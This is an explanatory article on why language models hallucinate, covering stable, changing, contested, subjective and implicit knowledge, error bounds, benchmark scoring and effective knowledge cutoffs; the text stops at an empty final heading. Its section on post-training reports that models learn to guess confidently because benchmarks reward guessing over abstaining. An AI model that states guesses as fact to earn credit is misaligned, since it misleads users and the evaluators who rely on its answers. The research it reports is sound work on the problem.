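# Why language models hallucinate on implicit, subjective and changing knowledge, and how this differs from errors on stable facts

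## What hallucination means and what makes a fact stable

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. From time to time a model produces a false statement in the same fluent and assured wording as a true one, and researchers call the result a hallucination. Most of their experiments use questions with one correct answer that stays the same from year to year. People ask chatbots many other things as well, as four short questions illustrate:

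- What is the chemical symbol for gold?
- Who is the finance minister of Japan?
- Is rent control fair?
- How does our ward arrange cover when a nurse calls in sick?

The symbol for gold is Au, as it was a century ago. The minister's name depends on when somebody asks. Informed people disagree about rent control, partly over its effects and partly over what fairness requires. The ward's arrangement may exist only in the habits of its staff. A chatbot can answer any of the four questions confidently, and the answers look much alike.

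### How a model acquires knowledge

Developers train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts that text better. The model learns facts as a by-product, since a model that reliably completes "the chemical symbol for gold is" has in effect stored the symbol. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual steps of the second stage, post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. People then rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training steers the first model toward responses that the second model scores highly.

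Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. It ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. To give the model later information, developers add retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. Software fetches documents, for example by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers.

Training text covers the four questions differently. Many texts give the symbol for gold, and they agree. Texts about the finance minister name a succession of people, and the newest name may be missing. Texts about rent control present every side of the argument. The training text probably contains nothing about the ward, though it contains plenty about how other hospitals handle sick leave. A search engine cannot find information about the ward either if nobody has written it down.

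### From unfaithful summaries to false claims about the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence rather than a false statement. Researchers found that small changes to an input could cause one. Work on automatic summaries took up the idea, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material the document does not contain. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of an article that reports an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that mentions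 a flood contains an extrinsic hallucination.

Under this scheme, a hallucination can be true. In one example from the 2020 paper, even the reference summary, which serves as the model answer, contains an extrinsic hallucination because it gives the year 2016, which is not in the article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that correct additions of this sort could improve a summary.

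People usually ask chatbots questions without supplying a document, so the old test can't be applied, and researchers began comparing answers with the world instead. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how the older pair of terms was replaced by factuality (whether the answer is correct about the world) and faithfulness (whether it keeps to the given context). It also describes an objection from some researchers that factuality and hallucination are separate. In their view, a hallucination is a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests built on a similar separation, judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. The choice of standard matters for changing facts. If a model names last year's finance minister, as its training text did, the answer is wrong about the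 world but consistent with the training data. The more common standard counts this as both a factual error and a hallucination, while the *HalluLens* standard appears to count it only as a factual error.

Liu and colleagues show the confusion with a smaller case. A user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would probably call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied sentence, while one who studies general question answering would mark it correct.

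*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls "hallucination" a misnomer because the word presupposes a system that has commitments about reality and can stray from them. It argues that what people label hallucination arises on the reader's side. This is a fair warning about the metaphor, but it hardly affects a definition that refers only to claims in the text and leaves open what, if anything, the model believes.

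### Hallucination as confident error

Two papers from 2026 propose reserving the term "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a hallucination as incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification. They argue that if every error counts, a model can avoid hallucinating only by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, which also withholds many correct answers. Under their definition, the model can instead give an answer and indicate how sure it is, so that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis for the reader to check. They add that hedging every answer equally gives the reader no information, so the hedge has to match the model's internal confidence in that particular answer, a property they call faithful uncertainty.

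Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reach nearly the same definition by criticizing how hallucination is measured. Older definitions required an error to be plausible, but current models write so fluently that almost everything they produce is plausible. Confidence is a more useful criterion, because a confident mistake gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The survey is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

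Kim and colleagues then split confident errors by whether the model ever answers correctly when the question is rephrased without added hints. If it does, the error is a "semantic illusion", a name that comes from a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two" although they know the story is about Noah. If no phrasing yields the right answer, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't access it. One cause they give is that the information dates from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

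Their figures also show how much the count depends on whether the tester allows the model to say "I don't know". On trivia questions, with two fairly small open models, about 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations when the instructions asked only for an answer. When the tests included an instruction that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share classed as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Some of that fall comes from the labelling rule. If the model never answers a question correctly but expresses doubt under any tested condition, the question is left out of the hallucination count, even if the reply to the original question, which an ordinary user would see, was confident and wrong.

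Both papers study facts that have one known answer. Yona and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguous questions and contested claims. The rephrasing test checks for a correct answer, so it can't be applied to a question like whether rent control is fair.

### A reference world, a view and a conflict policy

To extend the idea beyond trivia, one has to say what makes a claim false in the first place. Liu and colleagues argue that every earlier definition tacitly relied on the same three choices, and they propose to write them down:

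- The **reference world** fixes what is true for the task. It might be a document, a database, a set of clinical guidelines or the state of a computer. Formally it is a triple $W = (S, H, R)$: possible states, possible histories of interaction, and rules about which combinations can occur.
- The **view** $V(W, x)$ is the part of that world that the model can see when it receives the input $x$.
- The **conflict policy** $P$ settles which source prevails when sources disagree, for instance "the retrieved document overrides the model's memory".

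Given these, a truth function $T_{W,P}(x, c)$ labels each separate claim $c$ in the output true, false or unknown. The output counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is labeled false.

Suppose an article reports that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and a model's summary says that revenue exceeded expectations. The article is the reference world, the model can see all of it, and the policy is that the article takes precedence, so the claim is false. Now suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model answers Haruki Murakami. The model's view is empty because it has no text to consult, but its claim is still false because the reference world contains the correct answer, Jon Fosse.

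The three parts can vary separately, and the same group built a benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), on that principle. The paper gives the example of a software agent that has to find a configuration file. The agent may answer correctly when it sees the full directory listing, invent a path when it sees only part of the listing, and give a different wrong path when an out-of-date log contradicts what it currently sees. In the benchmark's simulated grid worlds, where a program can check whether each claim is true, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what it could directly observe and 25.3% of questions about what an action would cause, a difference that a single hallucination rate would have hidden.

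The definition has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues want to exclude cases in which a model has a correct picture of the facts but its training rewards confident-sounding answers. Their formal condition refers only to the claims in the output, so it cannot identify those cases. They also leave claims marked "unknown" outside the definition. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that a model that invents a rota for the ward is not hallucinating, because no reference source confirms or contradicts the rota. Li and colleagues, by contrast, count invented quotations and figures as hallucinations even where no record exists to refute them.

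The definitions are reasonably compatible, and together they describe a hallucination as a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact without suitable qualification. The reference world and the policy determine whether the claim is false or unsupported, and the wording determines whether the reader gets any warning.

### Stable facts and the other kinds

A fact is stable when all three choices are settled: the reference world does not change, the question alone determines the answer, and the sources agree, so no conflict policy is needed. Liu and colleagues treat the familiar answer key as this special case, a static world in which checking a claim means looking it up in a list. Other kinds of knowledge leave at least one of the three choices open.

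| Kind | Definition | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fact | One agreed answer, whoever asks and wherever and whenever they ask | Nothing |
| Changing fact | The correct answer depends on the date | Which version of the reference world applies |
| Contested question | Informed people disagree, because the evidence is unsettled or because values differ | Which conflict policy to use |
| Subjective question | The answer depends on a person's taste, values or point of view | Whose point of view supplies the reference world |
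| Implicit knowledge | People rely on it but seldom write it down: practical skill, local custom, common sense, unstated context | How the answer could come into the model's view |

A settled fact can be little known. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question asking which US television station first aired the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. The question has one permanent answer, but a model may well get it wrong. The statistical theory of errors, which deals with stable facts, addresses why models guess on such questions.

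The wording of a question can also determine whether its answer is stable. "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" has a fixed answer, while the answer to "Who won the latest Nobel Prize in Literature?" changes with each new award. For open-ended questions, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and versioned reference source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. An evaluator then measures agreement with the snapshot, but an answer that agrees with an old snapshot can still mislead someone who asks today.

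Questions can be contested, subjective or both. People dispute the evidence on whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, whereas whether coriander is pleasant is a matter of taste. Whether rent control is fair involves both difficulties. Li and colleagues allow for some of this by giving each question a set of one or more acceptable responses, but the set does not show which response suits the person asking. Liu and colleagues concede that a conflict policy may be subjective when sources disagree, and ask only that evaluators state which policy they use. Evaluators using this scheme therefore cannot determine whether rent control is fair, but they can still catch a model's false claim that economists all agree about it.

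Implicit knowledge includes what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot fully put into words. *Asymmetric Communication* stresses that users draw on such knowledge to notice a model's mistakes. A nurse who regularly works on the ward would see at once that a rota invented by a model was wrong, but an agency nurse on a first shift might follow it.

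A single question can be of several kinds. Suppose landlords in two neighbouring regions had to give one month's notice before raising the rent, and in January one region increased this to three months. A tenant in that region asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord has to give. The question is underspecified, meaning that it omits information needed to choose the right answer, in this case the region. "One month" is true in the neighbouring region and was true in the tenant's region until January, but it is now false for this tenant. An evaluator using last year's rules as the reference world would mark it correct. If the chatbot searches the web, it may find a dozen old guides that give one month and one official notice that gives three, so it needs a policy of preferring the newer official source. Landlords in the tenant's town may also customarily wait for the anniversary of the lease,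 which isn't documented on any page. If the tenant then asks whether three months is reasonable, the question is also contested and subjective.

The tenant's question involves two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more information would fix. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, because several answers are acceptable or the outcome is open. A model whose training ended before January lacks the new rule, which a search could supply, but a search would not show where the tenant lives. Yona and colleagues point out that the two kinds call for different wording, roughly "I do not recall" for missing knowledge and "it depends on what you meant" for an ambiguous question. "I think it is one month" would sound cautious to the tenant without mentioning the region or the change in January.

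## How hallucination arises on stable facts

A person's birthday is as stable as the chemical symbol for gold, but models handle the two very differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a strong open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

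Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out a statistical theory of errors on stable facts. They argue that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

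### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

The theory starts with a set of plausible responses and divides it into valid responses $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$, which gives errors no probability at all. The model learns an approximation $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the probability that it produces something in $E$:

$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$$

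A model can avoid all errors in this set-up by always writing "I don't know", but then it does not match the distribution of the training text. It can also avoid them by copying out a random training document, but then it fails to generalize beyond its samples. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that a model that fits the text well, after seeing a limited amount of it, will still make errors.

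They did so by way of a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a response and has to label it valid or erroneous. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: compute the probability it gives to the response, and label the response valid if that probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it labels wrongly, then

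$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The middle term is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from looking separately at the two ways to mislabel a response:

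- The classifier may accept an error. The model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, while the error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- The classifier may reject a valid response because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose such responses make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its own output below the threshold. Valid responses can fill only a sliver of that 10%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

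An unknown birthday can be used to check the bound. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

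The argument works only if $\delta$ is small, and the usual training objective gives a reason to expect that. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to real text. If the total probability of the responses above the threshold were too high or too low, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would reduce the penalty, so a model at a minimum of the penalty has a $\delta$ near zero. This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gives every response the same probability satisfies it even though its scores cannot separate valid responses from errors. The bound is informative mainly for base models, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

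### Facts without a pattern

Anything that makes it hard for a model to judge whether a statement is valid also causes errors in what it writes. One cause of difficulty is a model poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because language models process chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Birthdays are difficult because, unlike spelling, they follow no pattern that a model can learn from other examples, so knowing a million birthdays does not help it work out another.

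The arbitrary-fact theorem deals with this case. Each question $c$ has a single correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of all other questions, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The training data consist of $N$ examples. A singleton is a question that the data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

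$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The rate counts examples, not people. If eight out of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two obscure people, the singleton rate is 20%.

In a hypothetical corpus with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points, and the third is $(35 + 110.5)/10{,}000$, or about 1.46 points. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore about 18%, minus the miscalibration term. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model errs on no more than about 20.1% of questions, so the two bounds leave a narrow range for the lowest achievable error rate. With a million examples, the third term grows to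 11.8 points and the lower bound falls to 7.7%. With ten thousand, the lower bound drops below zero and no longer constrains the error rate.

The proof allows for a model that memorizes facts seen only once. The errors fall on facts missing from the training data, and these singletons are used only to estimate how often such missing facts come up. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. When the training data doesn't contain the answer to a question, the correct answer can be treated as if it were drawn after training. No classifier can then do better than a coin toss on average, and the factor of two turns the misclassification rate of one half into an error rate close to one.

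Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because how often writers abstain does not depend on whether the model has seen the answer. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs the calibrated model used to prove the upper bound. This model memorizes every answer it has seen. For any other question, it abstains as often as people do in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. If people decline to give a certain birthday 30% of the time, the model also declines 30% of the time and picks a random date in the other 70%.

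Tests so far support the theory, though in simplified settings. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training set was novel in simulations, and hallucination changed as an earlier version of the theorem predicts. Kalai and colleagues cite the same work as largely confirming the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

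Kalai and Vempala published that earlier version, which did not include prompts or abstention, in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) examines its limits. One form of the bound becomes uninformative when the training corpus is large relative to the number of facts missing from it. Assuming that the facts' probabilities are sufficiently regular removes this dependence, and a calibrated model's hallucination rate is then roughly the probability of the unseen facts. The newer theorem also assumes a strong regularity, since it treats every possible answer as equally likely. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of a person's native language, which their name often suggests.

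Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though few of these should be singletons, since people repeat them in CVs, catalogues and bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues point out that a lower bound permits higher hallucination rates, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee few hallucinations.

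### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, and several methods do reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $q$ of being correct has an expected score of $q$, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

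In a check of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

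OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. It is hard to dispute that such scoring favors guessing, but its effect on training is more of an inference, since it rests on the claim that developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores. Researchers could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models under different grading.

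### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model with probability $q$ of being right should then answer when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

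Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $q(1-t) > (1-q)t$, and cancelling the $qt$ terms leaves $q > t$. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. For the 0.75 target, the September 2025 version gives a penalty of 2, which would correspond to a target of two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.

A penalty of 1 point per wrong answer reverses the ranking on the original SimpleQA results. GPT-5-mini loses a net 4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini loses 56.2, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

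Several national exams penalise wrong answers, but telling a language model the penalty is a newer idea. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the instructions did not mention scoring and 0.18 when they did, so it adjusted its behaviour to the stakes, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores even though the instructions stated the rule.

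The same experiment tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard improved the results of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, it chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that comparison is not quite like for like.

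### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers have argued that no amount of training or better scoring can eliminate hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a proof by diagonalization. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the truth so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model at the same position in the list. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. They add a proof from the halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

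Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to anything the database and calculator can't handle. By the first theorem, it must be badly calibrated with respect to its training text, but this isn't a defect in a system meant to answer questions rather than imitate documents.

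The two sides treat abstention differently. The halting proof allows a model only two outputs, and the diagonal proof counts "I don't know" as a mistake because it differs from the designated answer. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) criticizes an earlier diagonal proof on this point and also objects that its "truth" is an adversarial invention. Xu also notes that Suzuki and colleagues showed that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small.

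Xu still concludes that hallucination is inevitable, but for a different reason. People want a model to go beyond what it has memorized. For example, a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2. But a model that generalizes can make mistakes, because in an open world nothing guarantees that new cases will resemble old ones.

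Other theorists study the same tension as a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering all valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for every hallucination rate above zero, there are collections of formal languages that no algorithm can generate at a lower rate, no matter how narrow its range of output. A formal language is a set of strings, so the result does not apply directly to a chatbot that can decline a question.

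The evidence favours Kalai and colleagues on the narrow claim that a system can avoid false statements by declining enough questions. Xu's argument shows why few people would want a system that declined everything it had not memorized. Neither argument establishes how many errors a useful model has to make.

### Assumptions that other kinds of knowledge break

The theory assumes a fixed division between valid responses and errors. But when Japan's finance minister is replaced, the old minister's name changes from a valid answer to an error. Xu's definition classes answers like "the capital of China is Chang'an" as outdated knowledge, not hallucination, though a user who is confidently given last year's name is still misled. Informed people also disagree about whether "rent control is fair" is valid or an error, so marking it in a benchmark means taking a side.

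A second assumption is that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors to make matters worse, and they mention that models repeat popular misconceptions, but they leave this out of the formal analysis. Changing facts break the assumption even though the text was correct when people wrote it. For example, a former minister's name may appear thousands of times. The singleton rate for that fact is zero, so the bound predicts no errors, yet the model may give the old name every time. Unlike errors about birthdays, which come from too little text, this error comes from plentiful text that is out of date.

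The arbitrary-fact theorem also requires each question to have one correct answer, apart from "I don't know". The more general bound allows many valid responses, but once they are as numerous as errors, the term $|V|/|E|$ reaches 1. Because the misclassification rate cannot be much above one half, the bound then no longer shows that the model must make errors. So neither result explains why a model would insist that coriander is delicious or present one side of the rent-control debate as settled. Confidence targets don't help much either, because they depend on the probability that an answer is correct.

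Another assumption is that users ask the kinds of questions that the training data answer. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. It fails completely for the ward's sick-leave arrangement. Turing's estimate covers facts that happen to be missing from a sample of what people write, not facts that nobody writes down.

Finally, the theory defines validity by the prompt and the response alone. Kalai and colleagues discuss this limit under the heading "Latent context", with the example of a user who asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones, but meant landlines. Their definition of an error cannot cover this case because the answer is wrong only because of what the user meant. They suggest extending the theory with hidden context that is available to a judge but not to the model, and they connect this to aleatoric uncertainty. The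 same problem affects the tenant's question about notice for a rent increase, because the same reply can be valid in one region and an error in another. A model that asked which region the tenant lives in would earn no credit under right-or-wrong grading.

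## Facts that change: why models state outdated answers as current

When a country replaces its finance minister, thousands of sentences become outdated that day. News reports, biographies and forum posts still name the predecessor, and hardly anyone updates them. A model trained on those pages learns the old name. Removing errors from the training data would not prevent this, because the sentences were correct when they were written.

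### How an old answer outweighs a new one

Training data mixes text written over many years, mostly without dates. A report that begins "The finance minister said on Tuesday" reads the same whether it comes from 2016 or 2024.

An older answer has also had longer to accumulate mentions. Suppose newspapers mention whoever is finance minister 100 times a year. A minister who served for nine years has 900 mentions, and a successor who has served for one year has 100. Pretraining rewards the model only for predicting this text. If $q$ is the probability that it gives to the former minister's name after words such as "the finance minister is", and the rest goes to the successor, the average penalty per mention is

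$$L(q) = -0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is smallest when $0.9/q = 0.1/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.9$. A model that fits its text perfectly therefore outputs the former minister's name 90% of the time, and if the software always picks the most likely next word, it does so every time. Training works against the correct answer, because a model that output the successor's name 90% of the time would have a penalty of about 2.08, compared with 0.33 for the one that fits the text. At this rate of coverage, the successor would need nine years in office before the text named both ministers equally often.

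When somebody then asks who the minister is, the model may not have today's date, since its weights don't track time. Even if the software supplies the date, the answer still has to allow for the possibility that someone else has taken office since the model's training text ended.

The example is simplified. A model predicts from all the preceding words, so "In 2016, the finance minister was" can lead to a different name than "The current finance minister is". But writers in every year use "current" and "is" about their own present, so this wording gives the model only limited help in finding the latest name. Developers can also give newer text more weight, and post-training can shift the proportions again.

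A model gets a rare birthday wrong because its training text contains too little about it. More text from the same years would probably help with the birthday, but when the question is who holds a ministerial post now, it would only reinforce the former minister's name. The model would also tend to give that name each time it was asked, so its uncertainty would give little warning of the error.

A model can give an outdated answer even when the change happened before its training text ended. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports two such answers from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta whose training text ended in September 2022. When asked who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, the model named Toshiba, although Sharp owned it by then. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left in December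 2020. A surplus of older text could explain both answers, but ignorance of events after the training text ended can't explain either.

### Effective cutoffs

A developer's stated cutoff usually marks the newest text in the training set, but that text may be a small part of it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a more useful date called the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. They collected monthly copies, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles. They measured how well various models predicted each copy and took the month with the best average result as each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

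For some models, the effective cutoff matches the date of the Wikipedia copy in the training set. Both dates are March 2020 for Pythia, a family of open research models, and the compilers of its training set deliberately repeated that copy three times. The training set of RedPajama, another open model, includes a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019.

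To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for copies of the articles. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training set were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 2023 Common Crawl release contains many article versions dating back to 2016, so adding a new release also adds much old text. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of FalconRW excluded every page hosted on Wikipedia itself, but the model matched Wikipedia text from around January 2020 because other sites republish the articles.

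Pythia also comes close to an experiment on proportions, because its developers trained a second version on the same collection after removing duplicates, including the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. This version had an earlier effective cutoff, although its sources were no older. The comparison is the best direct evidence for the mechanism, but Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predict whole articles. Most sentences in an article stay the same for years, so the method shows only indirectly which office-holder a model would name.

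Larger models had the same problem. Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, models of very different sizes had the same effective cutoff, as one would expect if they had learned the same proportions. An earlier test found something similar in answers to questions. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of questions sorted by how often the answer changes:

- **Never-changing:** What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping?
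- **Slow-changing**, over several years: How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?
- **Fast-changing**, within a year or less: Which game won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize, most recently?

Making the model larger did not reliably improve its accuracy on questions whose answers change quickly. A larger model can store more rare facts, but it can't learn this year's winner from training text that ends last year.

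The gap between stated and effective cutoffs persists in later models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Cheng and colleagues to Llama 3.1 8B and obtained a date of May 2019, although the model's training data ended in December 2023. They treat the 55-month difference as an error in estimating when the data ended, but it is informative about changing facts because it suggests that most of the relevant text is much older than the newest page. They also counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff in 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. These are years mentioned in the text, not publication dates, but they show how heavily the text leans toward the past.

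Models do not always favor outdated answers. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answer had changed, and graded the replies against both the outdated and the latest answers. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the latest answers, and OLMo 2.9 points higher. This is compatible with the mechanism, which favors whichever answer has more text supporting it. A finding that overturns medical practice may attract more discussion than the practice it replaces, whereas a new minister starts with no coverage as the officeholder.

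Researchers can also estimate a model's effective cutoff from its answers, without access to its internal probabilities. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had the model DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news articles. They then selected 1,713 about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, including one about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped sharply.

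| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Sharp drops in score | Questions refused after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Grok-4's knowledge stayed fairly even until its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023, nearly two years before its stated cutoff, and later to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023, then added a smaller amount of newer text. Refusals make this explanation less certain, because a model that declines a question scores nothing even if its weights contain the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half of the questions in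 the middle period.

Asking the models for their cutoffs gave less accurate dates. Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, two years before its scores dropped. A user who asks a chatbot how up to date it is may therefore get another outdated answer.

### How models represent time

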